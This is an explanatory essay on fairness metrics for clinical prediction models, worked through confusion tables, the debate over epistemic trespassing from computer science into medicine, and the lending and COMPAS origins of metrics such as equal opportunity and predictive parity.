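# Epistemic trespassing in clinical AI: fairness metrics from computer science and their missing ethical grounding

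## Clinical prediction models and how their fairness is measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now or will have an outcome later. Some models use a few facts that a doctor types into a web page, while others use hundreds of variables from hospital records. Doctors consult them when deciding whom to test, treat or refer. A model can work worse for some groups of patients than for others. Researchers look for this with fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare a model's outputs or errors between groups or individuals to detect unfair treatment. Computer scientists devised many of these metrics and tested them on credit scores, hiring and predictions of criminal recidivism, and medical researchers later adopted them. Some critics call this transfer epistemic trespassing, which means relying on expertise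 in one field to judge questions in another where one lacks the relevant evidence or skills.

### From a risk to a decision

ADNEX is a diagnostic model, meaning it concerns a condition the patient already has or does not have. It estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant in a woman due for surgery. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients, and surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery before the diagnosis is certain.

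PREVENT is a prognostic model, a set of equations that estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next 10 and 30 years. The American Heart Association introduced it in 2023, using data from more than 3 million US adults. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) lists body mass index, blood sugar and kidney function among the inputs that PREVENT added to the older equations. PREVENT's developers also dropped race as a predictor.

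To act on a predicted risk, a clinic needs a decision threshold, the risk above which doctors flag or treat a patient. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that this threshold should be chosen for medical reasons, not statistical ones. It can be calculated from the benefit B of treating a patient who has the disease and the harm H of treating one who does not. A patient with risk p gains pB − (1 − p)H on average from treatment, which is positive when p exceeds H / (B + H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is one in ten.

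Many recommend a 10% risk threshold for ADNEX. A surgeon who adopts it accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. With a 5% threshold, the limit is 19, and with a 40% threshold, it is three for every two necessary operations. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced defensible thresholds from 5% to 40%, so people who know the disease well can differ by a factor of eight on the risk at which to act.

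Professional societies set the risk thresholds that guide treatment for heart disease. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), under the US guideline of March 2026 doctors may consider cholesterol-lowering drugs at a 10-year risk of 3% to just under 5%, and should consider them, after a discussion with the patient, at 5% to just under 10%. At 10% and above, the American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026) gives a stricter cholesterol goal.

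Changing such a threshold affects millions of people. The 2018 guideline used a threshold of 7.5% and older equations that overestimated risk by 40% to 80%. An earlier projection found that combining PREVENT with the 7.5% threshold would make about 14.3 million fewer US adults eligible for statins. Spitz and colleagues also used PREVENT, but estimated that the new guideline makes 11.2 million more eligible because it lowers the threshold and adds other grounds for treatment, such as chronic kidney disease.

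### Reading a confusion table

Suppose a model assesses 100 patients, 20 of whom have the disease, and flags 40 of the 100 at some threshold. A confusion table sorts the patients by whether the model flagged them and whether they have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

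The base rate, the share of the group that has the disease, is 20 in 100, or 20%. The model flagged 16 of the 20 patients with the disease, so its sensitivity (also called the true-positive rate) is 80%. It also flagged 24 of the 80 patients without the disease, so its false-positive rate is 30%. Of the 40 patients it flagged, 16 have the disease, so its positive predictive value is 40%.

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate start from the patient's true condition, which nobody knows at the moment of prediction. Positive predictive value starts from the flag, which the doctor can see, and Van Calster and colleagues consider it more clinically relevant for that reason. However, *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for cardiologists, warns that predictive values depend on how common the disease is, so they shift from one set of patients to another.

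The same calculation can be done with real patients, using a later study of ADNEX in which 434 of 894 women had a malignant tumor, a base rate of 49%. At the low threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of these 434 women for advanced surgery and missed only 20, but it also flagged 164 of the 460 women with benign tumors. Its sensitivity was therefore 95%, its false-positive rate 36% and its positive predictive value 72%.

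Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients assigned a 10% risk have the outcome. Calibration matters most when doctors act at a fixed risk threshold, because a model that underestimates risk will place some patients below the threshold who belong above it.

### Comparing groups and comparing individuals

Now suppose that the 100 patients in the table are men, and that the same model, at the same threshold, assesses 100 women. Again 20 have the disease. This time the model flags 12 of those 20, and 24 of the 80 women without the disease. Sex is here the sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups. A group fairness metric takes one number from each group's table and reports the gap:

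| Number compared | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Share flagged | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 33% | 7 points |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

If a model misses eight ill women for every four ill men but has the same false-positive rate for both sexes, a researcher who compares only false-positive rates would report perfect equality. One who compares sensitivity, as the equal opportunity metric does, would report a large disparity. Both calculations would be correct, but the choice of which rate to compare is made before the calculation and needs its own justification.

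Computing a group metric requires knowing which group each patient belongs to, and that is not always possible. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, point out that US clinical datasets routinely record race and ethnicity, while Danish law forbids or tightly restricts their collection. Leaving the attribute out of the model does not make the comparison unnecessary. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, explain that other variables, such as zip code, often carry much of the same information. PREVENT has no race variable but uses zip code as a stand-in for social deprivation, so whether it works equally well across racial groups still needs to be checked with data.

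Individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness*, requires that any two people who are similar for the purpose of a task receive similar treatment. Someone first defines a distance between every two people, from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely different. The algorithm may make decisions partly at random, but two people's chances of a given decision may not differ by more than the distance between them. If two patients are 0.1 apart, and one has a 70% chance of referral, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%.

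Their motive was that equality between groups can hide unfairness to individuals. In the example above, a clinic could flag equal shares of men and women by adding the first four unflagged women on an alphabetical list. This would close the 4-point gap but hardly help the women with undetected disease. A rule about similar patients would prevent this if the distance between patients depended only on their health, because two women in the same state of health would then need the same chance of being flagged, whatever their names.

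The difficulty with individual fairness is deciding how alike two patients are, on which facts, and who should judge. Dwork and colleagues called justifying this measure of distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organization might supply it. Their only medical example was a cardiology project that retrieved similar past patients for doctors to consult, and they conceded that it did not provide the measure they needed. More than a decade later, Xu and colleagues found that the lack of such a measure still limits the practical use of individual fairness. Some critics add that similar treatment is not enough to make a decision fair, since everyone can receive the same poor care.

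Group metrics have therefore become the norm. *What is Fair?* (2024), a review of fairness definitions for machine learning in health, treats group fairness as the most common framework and individual fairness as an emerging one, alongside causal approaches. A causal approach might compare a patient's prediction with the one the same patient would have received as a member of another group. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) collected 63 metrics, of which only two were individual, although its search excluded causal definitions.

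### Before the threshold and after it

All four gaps between the men and women in the example depend on the threshold. If the clinic lowered it, the model would flag more people of both sexes, and each gap could widen, shrink or change direction. Metrics of this type are called threshold-dependent because researchers first turn each predicted risk into a yes or a no and then compare the results. Probability-based metrics compare the predicted risks themselves, without applying a threshold.

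Threshold-dependent metrics are less useful when the threshold has no medical justification. Matos and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues of models that predicted death and readmission for intensive-care patients. Yang and colleagues used a 50% cutoff, for demonstration, and found higher false-positive rates among patients who were older, Black or female, among other groups. By the algebra given earlier, a 50% cutoff makes sense only if a false alarm does as much harm as a correct alarm does good, and Van Calster and colleagues argue that the two kinds of error are almost never equally serious in medicine. The gaps may well persist at a threshold that doctors would choose, but a comparison at 50% cannot establish that.

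Probability-based metrics avoid this problem, and different types measure quite different things. Some compare calibration across groups. Research cited by Chakradeo and colleagues found that the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, a prognostic model for type 2 diabetes, underestimated risk in Black people and overestimated it in White people. A doctor who applied one risk threshold to everybody would then offer prevention to too few Black patients and too many White ones.

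Other probability-based metrics compare how well the model ranks patients in different groups. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. ADNEX scored 0.91 in the study of 894 women but was poorly calibrated, as 23% more of them had malignant tumors than its estimates implied. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although clinicians following the model would then avoid advanced surgery for even the women at highest risk. Two groups can therefore have identical AUROCs while the estimates for one of them are all far too low.

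Which type of fairness metric fits depends partly on how doctors use the model. With PREVENT, the doctor and patient discuss a percentage, so it has to mean the same thing for everyone, which calibration measures. A hospital ward's alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) either sounds or does not, so patients experience its errors at the alarm level actually used. Checking the predicted probabilities is still useful for such an alarm, since it can show that the alarm goes wrong for one group because the model underestimates that group's risk.

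### The complaint about borrowed metrics

In a May 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Matos and colleagues observe that fairness metrics come largely from computer science, and that researchers often evaluate them on cases outside health care, such as recidivism prediction and credit scoring. They write in the discussion section that these metrics often emerge in isolation or risk epistemic trespassing "in the absence of a clear ethical or theoretical foundation", which raises concerns about whether they suit clinical use.

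The reviewers make the charge of epistemic trespassing in one hedged sentence, as an argument and not a finding. They gathered definitions from published papers and appraised them by expert judgment, but did not test whether metrics from computer science serve patients worse than metrics from medicine. For the term, they cite a 2024 paper by Watkins and Chen about how research on algorithmic fairness misuses the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb associated with US discrimination law.

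Matos and colleagues do not object to a metric merely because computer scientists invented it. They name equal opportunity as a metric that has been rigorously studied and is grounded in ethical or legal principles, and they cite for it the same paper they had cited as an example of testing on credit scores. Their example of a metric introduced with minimal justification is the equity-scaled AUROC, which lowers a model's ranking score when groups differ. It comes from medical research, in a paper about a glaucoma dataset. Their examples show that a metric's field of origin does not determine whether it has a foundation. Each metric needs a reason why doctors owe their patients equality on that particular number.

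## What epistemic trespassing means and whether it fits fairness metrics

Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) defines epistemic trespassing as judging questions outside one's expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for his chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects, and Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

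### Experts, fields and shared questions

Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Expertise in this sense doesn't depend on diplomas or job titles, and it doesn't require being right. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. A field is a set of questions, and it can be much narrower than a university department. A computer scientist who has spent years working on sepsis alarms with intensive-care doctors may be an expert on them, while a professor of medicine who has never studied one may not be.

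Trespassing is harder to avoid when a question belongs to more than one field. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. One example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, because geologists, paleontologists, climatologists and oceanographers each hold part of the evidence.

An expert who answers a hybridized question alone may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. A chemist who can read a clinical trial but has not looked at the trials of vitamin C lacks the evidence, while one who has every trial report but cannot tell a good trial from a bad one lacks the skills.

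Ballantyne argues that in all these cases, experts who recognize the gap have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they have a good defense. The reason concerns how they reached their answer and is not evidence that the answer is false, since a trespasser can be right by luck. He does not say how far confidence should fall. He also does not object to experts looking into another field's questions, as long as they do not hold confident opinions about them.

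If a charge of epistemic trespassing is correct, someone trusted a fairness metric without sufficient grounds. The charge alone can't establish whether the metric misleads doctors, because that question requires evidence from clinics.

### Three defenses

Ballantyne considers three defenses a trespasser might offer and thinks each will seldom work. The most dismissive is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. He accepts this defense against astrology, whose practitioners have evidence and skills he lacks but no reliable method. But outsiders can easily misjudge a serious field's work as worthless. To check their judgment, they usually have to learn a good deal of the field, and a critic who has learned enough is no longer trespassing.

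A trespasser might instead claim to have conclusive evidence from their own field. Ballantyne would then ask why that evidence has not ended the debate. Someone with conclusive evidence should be able to explain this, but few can.

He expects that trespassers will most often claim that their skills carry over to the new field. Psychologists tested such transfer in an experiment first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941. They taught one group of boys how water bends light, then had all the boys fire BB guns at an underwater target. When the target's depth changed, the boys who had been taught needed fewer shots to hit it. The new task was nearly the same as the old one, which makes transfer easier. In a later study, participants who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare, although the two had the same underlying structure.

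People can also apply a skill where it does not belong. Researchers told middle-school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. One student who answered 36 explained that this is what you do in such problems. People can easily make the same mistake with fairness metrics, because software will compute a gap between any two groups in any dataset, whether or not the gap has anything to do with fairness.

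Trespassers also tend to have no track record in the new field, and without its background knowledge they cannot apply most of their skills well. Even if their skills transfer, they still lack the other field's evidence. Ballantyne allows one good sign, which is that the trespasser knows in advance that the problems in both fields share a deep structure.

He recommends that experts either learn the other field or give confident answers only to questions their own field can settle. They may also make conditional claims about what follows if the other field establishes a given claim. Because he suspects that most important questions require some trespassing, he suggests that experts test their answers on colleagues from the other field. He compares this to an easement, the legal right to cross a neighbor's land.

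### Replies to Ballantyne

Some philosophers think experts are entitled to judge questions in a neighboring field more often than Ballantyne allows, because fields overlap. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, and the hematologist in charge refuses because the patient cannot absorb enough nutrition to qualify. The hematologist has overruled a cancer specialist on cancer treatment but has done nothing wrong, because the objection rests on medical knowledge that both doctors share. On this view, an expert's authority in another field extends as far as the two fields overlap on the question at hand. A hospital's lawyer, for example, can speak with authority about the legal criteria for brain death but not about ventilator settings.

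Computer science and medicine both have expertise in counting errors, so a hospital should listen if a computer scientist says it has miscalculated a false-positive rate. The two fields overlap much less on what a false alarm does to a patient. *Friend or Foe?*, another defense of boundary crossing, warns that a strictly negative view of trespassing would call into question the methods of whole interdisciplinary fields. Clinical prediction is one of these fields, because building or testing a model like ADNEX takes skills from more than one discipline.

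Others suspect that scholars use the charge of trespassing to protect their turf. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* (Noahpinion), Noah Smith discusses Ballantyne's example of the biologist Richard Dawkins, whom philosophers of religion accuse of trespassing. Smith asks why the philosophers should own the subject when clergy and sociologists also have claims on it. Several readers told Smith that many scholars of religious studies regard the philosophers as the trespassers.

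The same dispute could arise over fairness, on which lawyers, economists, philosophers and patients all have views. Ballantyne's definition partly avoids the objection because it depends on which evidence and skills a question needs, not on which profession addressed it first. But people disagree far more about what counts as skill in ethics than in pharmacology, so trespassing on ethics is harder to prove.

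Ballantyne's principle gives a reason to lower confidence only to experts who recognize that they are trespassing, and Pauling apparently never did. In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) seeks an account that also covers trespassers who do not acknowledge it, and that treats their expertise as part of what goes wrong. DiPaolo argues that they abuse their authority as experts and neglect how vulnerable novices are to it. For example, Pauling's prizes could persuade people who had no way to check his claims about vitamins.

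Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, grant that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but do not excuse them. They argue that long experience in a field teaches people whose opinions to take seriously and how cautiously to dissent, and that trespassers almost always lack this know-how. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, explains why outsiders find it hard to acquire. They can easily learn that neuroscientists should defer to the physicists who refine brain scanners. Knowing how much weight to give findings from another field is harder, because the right weight differs between fields and even between subfields.

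### Whether a metric can trespass

The question "Is this clinical model fair?" is clearly hybridized. In the earlier example, a model flagged 16 of 20 ill men and 12 of 20 ill women, a gap of 20 percentage points in sensitivity. A statistician would object that 20 ill patients of each sex are too few. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 48 points in the men's favor to 8 points in the women's. A doctor would know what happens to the people the model missed. The next visit may catch a slow-growing disease in time, but a patient with sepsis may die before then.

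Neither the statistician nor the doctor can say, from their own expertise, whether the clinic owes men and women equal sensitivity or should find as many ill people as it can, because that is a question of ethics and sometimes of law. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, a 2025 review, calls choosing one fairness metric over another a policy choice, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening. Xu and colleagues advise developers to consult legal and subject-matter experts before deciding whether to use an algorithm at all.

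Ballantyne's trespassers are people, while Matos and colleagues criticized metrics. A metric cannot trespass by itself because it has no evidence or skills and makes no judgments. The charge applies only if someone confidently asserts that the metric shows whether a clinical model is fair, without the medical or ethical grounds for saying so. On DiPaolo's view, it also matters who relies on the assertion. Hospitals may rely on it, and so may patients, who cannot check it.

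Matos and colleagues cite *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) for the term, and that paper tries to extend it from people to formulas. It quotes Ballantyne's definition and applies it to what Watkins and Chen call premature abstraction. An earlier version (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) sets out the steps. Somebody takes a statement that holds in one setting, drops the details that made it hold there, and asserts that the looser statement holds in a wider setting. Somebody then applies the looser statement to a particular dataset. This last step is logically valid, and the error is in the generalization before it. The papers' example is the four-fifths rule from US employment regulation, which became a general fairness metric.

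This version of the charge lets a critic fault a metric's history without accusing anyone in particular. But the mistake it describes is no longer specific to outsiders, because an employment lawyer could have made the same bad generalization, and nobody would call that trespassing.

Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness software packages that compute the ratio between two groups' rates of favorable decisions. Six suggested 0.8 as a pass mark, taken from the employment rule. The seventh, Microsoft's Fairlearn, calls the result a selection rate ratio, suggests no pass mark and warns users about carrying metrics from one setting to another. Watkins and colleagues commended its developers for avoiding epistemic trespassing. Since the arithmetic is the same in all seven, the objection to the other six can only be to the claims that come with it.

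The distinction between measuring a disparity and judging it unfair also applies in medicine. Doctors have long used sensitivity to judge diagnostic tests, so a computer scientist who compares it between men and women is using a familiar medical measure. A sensitivity of 80% for men and 60% for women is a finding about counts, and concluding from it that the model is unfair to women requires further premises about harm and about what a clinic owes its patients. Calling a model fair because the gap is below five points also requires such premises, and a hospital should ask for them even when the verdict is reassuring.

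### A computer scientist proposes a metric

Suppose a computer scientist who has worked on lending proposes that hospitals judge their models by equal opportunity, meaning equal sensitivity in each group. She could hardly claim that medicine is irrelevant, because the harm of a missed case depends on the disease and its treatment. Her own field does have conclusive results, such as a proof cited by Xu and colleagues that several common fairness metrics cannot all hold at once, except in highly restricted special cases. Clinical experience could not overturn that proof, but the proof does not settle which metric a hospital should give up.

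Her best defense is that her skills transfer, and for part of the work it succeeds. A confusion table sorts borrowers and patients in the same way, so the two problems share the deep structure that Ballantyne requires. It is much less certain that the errors mean the same thing. A lender who wrongly flags an applicant as a bad risk may refuse a loan, whereas a clinic that wrongly flags a patient usually offers a test or treatment, which may do harm but is not a refusal.

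Fairness metrics also have a limited track record in medicine. Paulus and Kent wrote in *Predictably unequal* (2020) that the use of fairness principles in clinical decisions had received little attention. *Fairness metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2025), an earlier version of the review by Matos and colleagues, found that only 18 of 62 metrics were explicitly developed for health care. It described their clinical validation as limited.

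She can avoid the charge by making only a conditional claim. If missed cases are the harm that matters here, and if the hospital owes every group equal protection from it, then the gap in sensitivity measures how far the model falls short. Ballantyne treats such conditional claims as part of the expert's own field. A disclaimer does not have the same effect. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that expert witnesses in court do not avoid trespassing merely by adding that they are not speaking as experts. A paper that declares a model fair and then advises readers to consult a clinician is open to a similar objection, because it still claims that the model is fair. Working with a doctor and an ethicist from the start would give her the easement that Ballantyne recommends, though she would have to know which ones to ask.

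### A clinician takes a metric from a package

Chakradeo and colleagues explain that developers who follow TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, should address fairness, so doctors who develop models now have a reason to look for a fairness metric. A busy doctor may well install a package and follow its tutorial. IBM's AI Fairness 360 had a tutorial on medical spending, which Watkins and colleagues quote as advising that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 is typically desirable for fair predictions. The model in the example flagged 40% of the men and 36% of the women. Its ratio is 0.9, so it passes, although it misses twice as many ill women as ill men.

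This doctor knows the disease but may lack the computer scientist's knowledge of statistics. Having just installed a statistics package, the doctor cannot claim that statistics is irrelevant. Experience on the ward will not settle the matter either, since a doctor may never learn what happened to patients the model failed to flag, and no one can see a gap between groups in a handful of cases. Skills are a better defense than they might seem, because doctors already interpret the sensitivity and predictive value of diagnostic tests, and comparing those numbers between men and women takes little additional skill.

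The doctor's most natural reply is that they made no judgment and relied on people who know, which is not one of Ballantyne's three replies. Ballantyne accepts that novices can sometimes responsibly take an answer from experts, and this seems right for the arithmetic. But the developers of a general software package are not experts on what makes a model fair to patients, and their pass mark came from the regulation of hiring. The doctor has deferred to the wrong people, and avoiding that takes the know-how that Levy and Varley describe. Leaving the pass mark out of a package does not always prevent the mistake. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one in Fairlearn, found none, and taken the 80% from AI Fairness 360.

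## What the metrics were built for: credit, recidivism and hiring

Like the 80% pass mark, other common fairness metrics were developed for a particular decision, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant. The people who proposed and defended each formula gave reasons for it, and a clinic that uses the formula needs to know whether those reasons apply to patients.

In the formulas below, Y is the true outcome, Ŷ is the model's prediction and A is the sensitive attribute. Each is either 0 or 1. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the share of group 0 for whom the model predicts 1.

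### Hiring and equal shares

Demographic parity requires the model to select equal shares of both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

This formula leaves out the true outcome Y, so a researcher can check it without knowing who would have done the job well. This helps in hiring, because an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, and a prejudiced manager may have written the performance ratings of those who were hired. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends the metric where bias or poor measurement makes the recorded outcome untrustworthy, and where a regulation sets a standard for the shares. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, likewise considers it well suited to employment and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

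The disparate impact ratio divides one share by the other:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the US rule of thumb for hiring into a mathematical definition. A dataset has disparate impact if the minority group's rate of favourable outcomes, divided by the majority group's, is 0.8 or lower. An employer who hires 30% of White applicants and 21% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.7, which meets the definition. The moral concern behind it is that a procedure can look neutral and still shut out one group far more often than another, whatever the employer intended.

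Feldman and colleagues noted that the US Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" for disparate impact, and that an employer can defend a disparity as a business necessity. Their definition also ignores statistical significance. If an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.67, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 1.

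Both formulas have a serious drawback when base rates differ. Suppose that 90% of the applicants in one group and 60% in the other could do a job. An employer who hired every capable applicant and no one else would have a hiring-rate ratio of 0.67 and fail the 80% test. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argue that a perfect predictor can hardly count as discriminatory.

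Someone who favors equal shares could reply that earlier discrimination, for example in schools, may have caused the gap in qualifications, and that employers should help correct it. Dwork and colleagues connected demographic parity with this aim, which they called "fair affirmative action". The disagreement is about whether a decision maker should make up for past injustice or only avoid adding to it. That is a reasonable debate in hiring, where a job benefits almost anyone who gets it, but it is much less clear that a group benefits from receiving its share of biopsies.

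### Lending and equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues proposed two metrics that take the true outcome into account. In their lending example, Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means that the applicant gets a loan. Equal opportunity requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default (Y = 0). A perfect predictor satisfies both metrics, whatever the base rates.

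Hardt and colleagues' moral argument is that lenders should bear the losses from uncertain predictions, because a lender can invest in better data and a rejected applicant cannot. If a lender's data predict repayment poorly for one group, the lender cannot tell which members are reliable and may refuse many who would have repaid. Equal opportunity requires the lender to lower that group's threshold until its reliable members qualify at the same rate as those in other groups, and to absorb the extra defaults.

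They estimated the cost with 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. The outcome was whether a person had fallen at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months. The groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and White non-Hispanic people. Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender who profits from any group of borrowers of whom more than 82% avoid default, which corresponds to a common cutoff of 620 for prime loans. Such a lender loses about 4.6 times as much on a defaulter as it gains on a good customer. They then calculated the most profitable thresholds under five rules:

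| Rule | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group gets its most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race blind | Use one threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Accept equal shares of each group's non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Accept equal shares of non-defaulters and equal shares of defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Accept equal shares of each group | 69.8% |

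The race-blind rule cost the lender almost nothing, but among people who would not default, it made qualifying much harder for Black people than for White or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed this gap. Equal opportunity removed it for less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as the group whose behavior is hardest to predict.

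These calculations are for a hypothetical lender, and the percentages would change with the cost of a default. They do show that the choice of metric can matter a good deal, and that the lender bears the loss, as Hardt and colleagues intended. In a clinic, the burden would fall mostly on patients, who would undergo additional unnecessary tests if a hospital lowered the threshold for one group to equalize sensitivity. Equal sensitivity may still be justified, but an argument based on the lender's losses does not establish that.

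The method for reaching equalized odds is also easier to accept in lending than in medicine, where it would decide some patients' treatment at random. One threshold per group is generally not enough, so Hardt and colleagues gave each group two. Everyone above the higher threshold gets a loan, nobody below the lower one does, and people in between are approved at random.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that their own metrics cannot distinguish between two situations that most people would judge differently. In one, the most accurate score uses a fact such as the language spoken at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it reveals a person's race. In the other, the most accurate score uses income, repayment depends on income alone, and income differs between races. They chose numbers that give race, outcome and score the same joint distribution in both situations. Any metric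 computed only from those three quantities, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, therefore gives the same result for both.

Telling the two apart requires knowing how the inputs relate to the outcome in the world. Hardt and colleagues concluded that their test can neither prove nor disprove fairness, and that resolving such concerns requires substantial investigation of the particular domain. A hospital that treats equal opportunity as proof of fairness is therefore claiming more for the metric than its inventors did.

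### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores with what happened afterward and reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

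ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants. ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction of recidivism. It treated any new arrest within two years as recidivism, except for traffic tickets and some minor violations.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
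| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to score above 4. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as a positive prediction, Black defendants were three times as likely to receive one.

Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied a different criterion, predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values:

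P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

Predictive parity is meant to ensure that a flag means the same thing whoever receives it. If 60% of flagged defendants in each group are arrested again, a judge has no reason to take the flag more seriously in one group than in the other. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS approximately satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or higher.

ProPublica's complaint corresponds to what Chouldechova calls error-rate balance, which requires equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates across groups. A false-negative rate is one minus sensitivity, so for yes-or-no predictions this is the same as equalized odds. To show why it matters, Chouldechova calculated how the errors affect defendants' penalties. If defendants above the cutoff receive a 12-month penalty and the others receive none, the average difference in penalty between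 groups, among people who would not reoffend, is 12 months multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. With the Broward County figures, the difference is about two and a half months more for Black defendants.

Longer criminal records explain only part of this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

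The argument about penalties applies only where a high score leads to a penalty. Chouldechova points out that officials use some risk scores to direct help to people with high scores, and limits the analysis to scores that lead to penalties. A clinical flag usually leads to an offer of care, so a higher false-positive rate for one group of patients may do harm, but not the kind that made the COMPAS case famous.

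The data have two weaknesses. First, they record new arrests rather than new offenses. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police had cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many offenders never enter the record. If police catch offenders in one group more often, comparisons based on arrests may mislead. Second, ProPublica made a mistake in building its dataset. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), correcting it lowers the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake affected predictive values but had little effect on false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

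### Why the criteria conflict

Both sides had calculated correctly, but Chouldechova showed that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides' fairness criteria. The proof is a few lines of arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false-positive rate and PPV its positive predictive value. As shares of the whole group, the true positives are p × sensitivity and the false positives are (1 − p) × FPR.

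Since PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore

[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × sensitivity] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

The 100 men in the earlier example had a base rate of 20%, a positive predictive value of 40% and a sensitivity of 80%. The formula gives 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.3, which matches the 30% in their table.

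If two groups have the same positive predictive value and sensitivity but different base rates, the factor p / (1 − p) differs, so their false-positive rates must differ too, unless the model makes no false positives. For COMPAS, p / (1 − p) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. Even with identical predictive value and sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because sensitivity was also higher for Black defendants.

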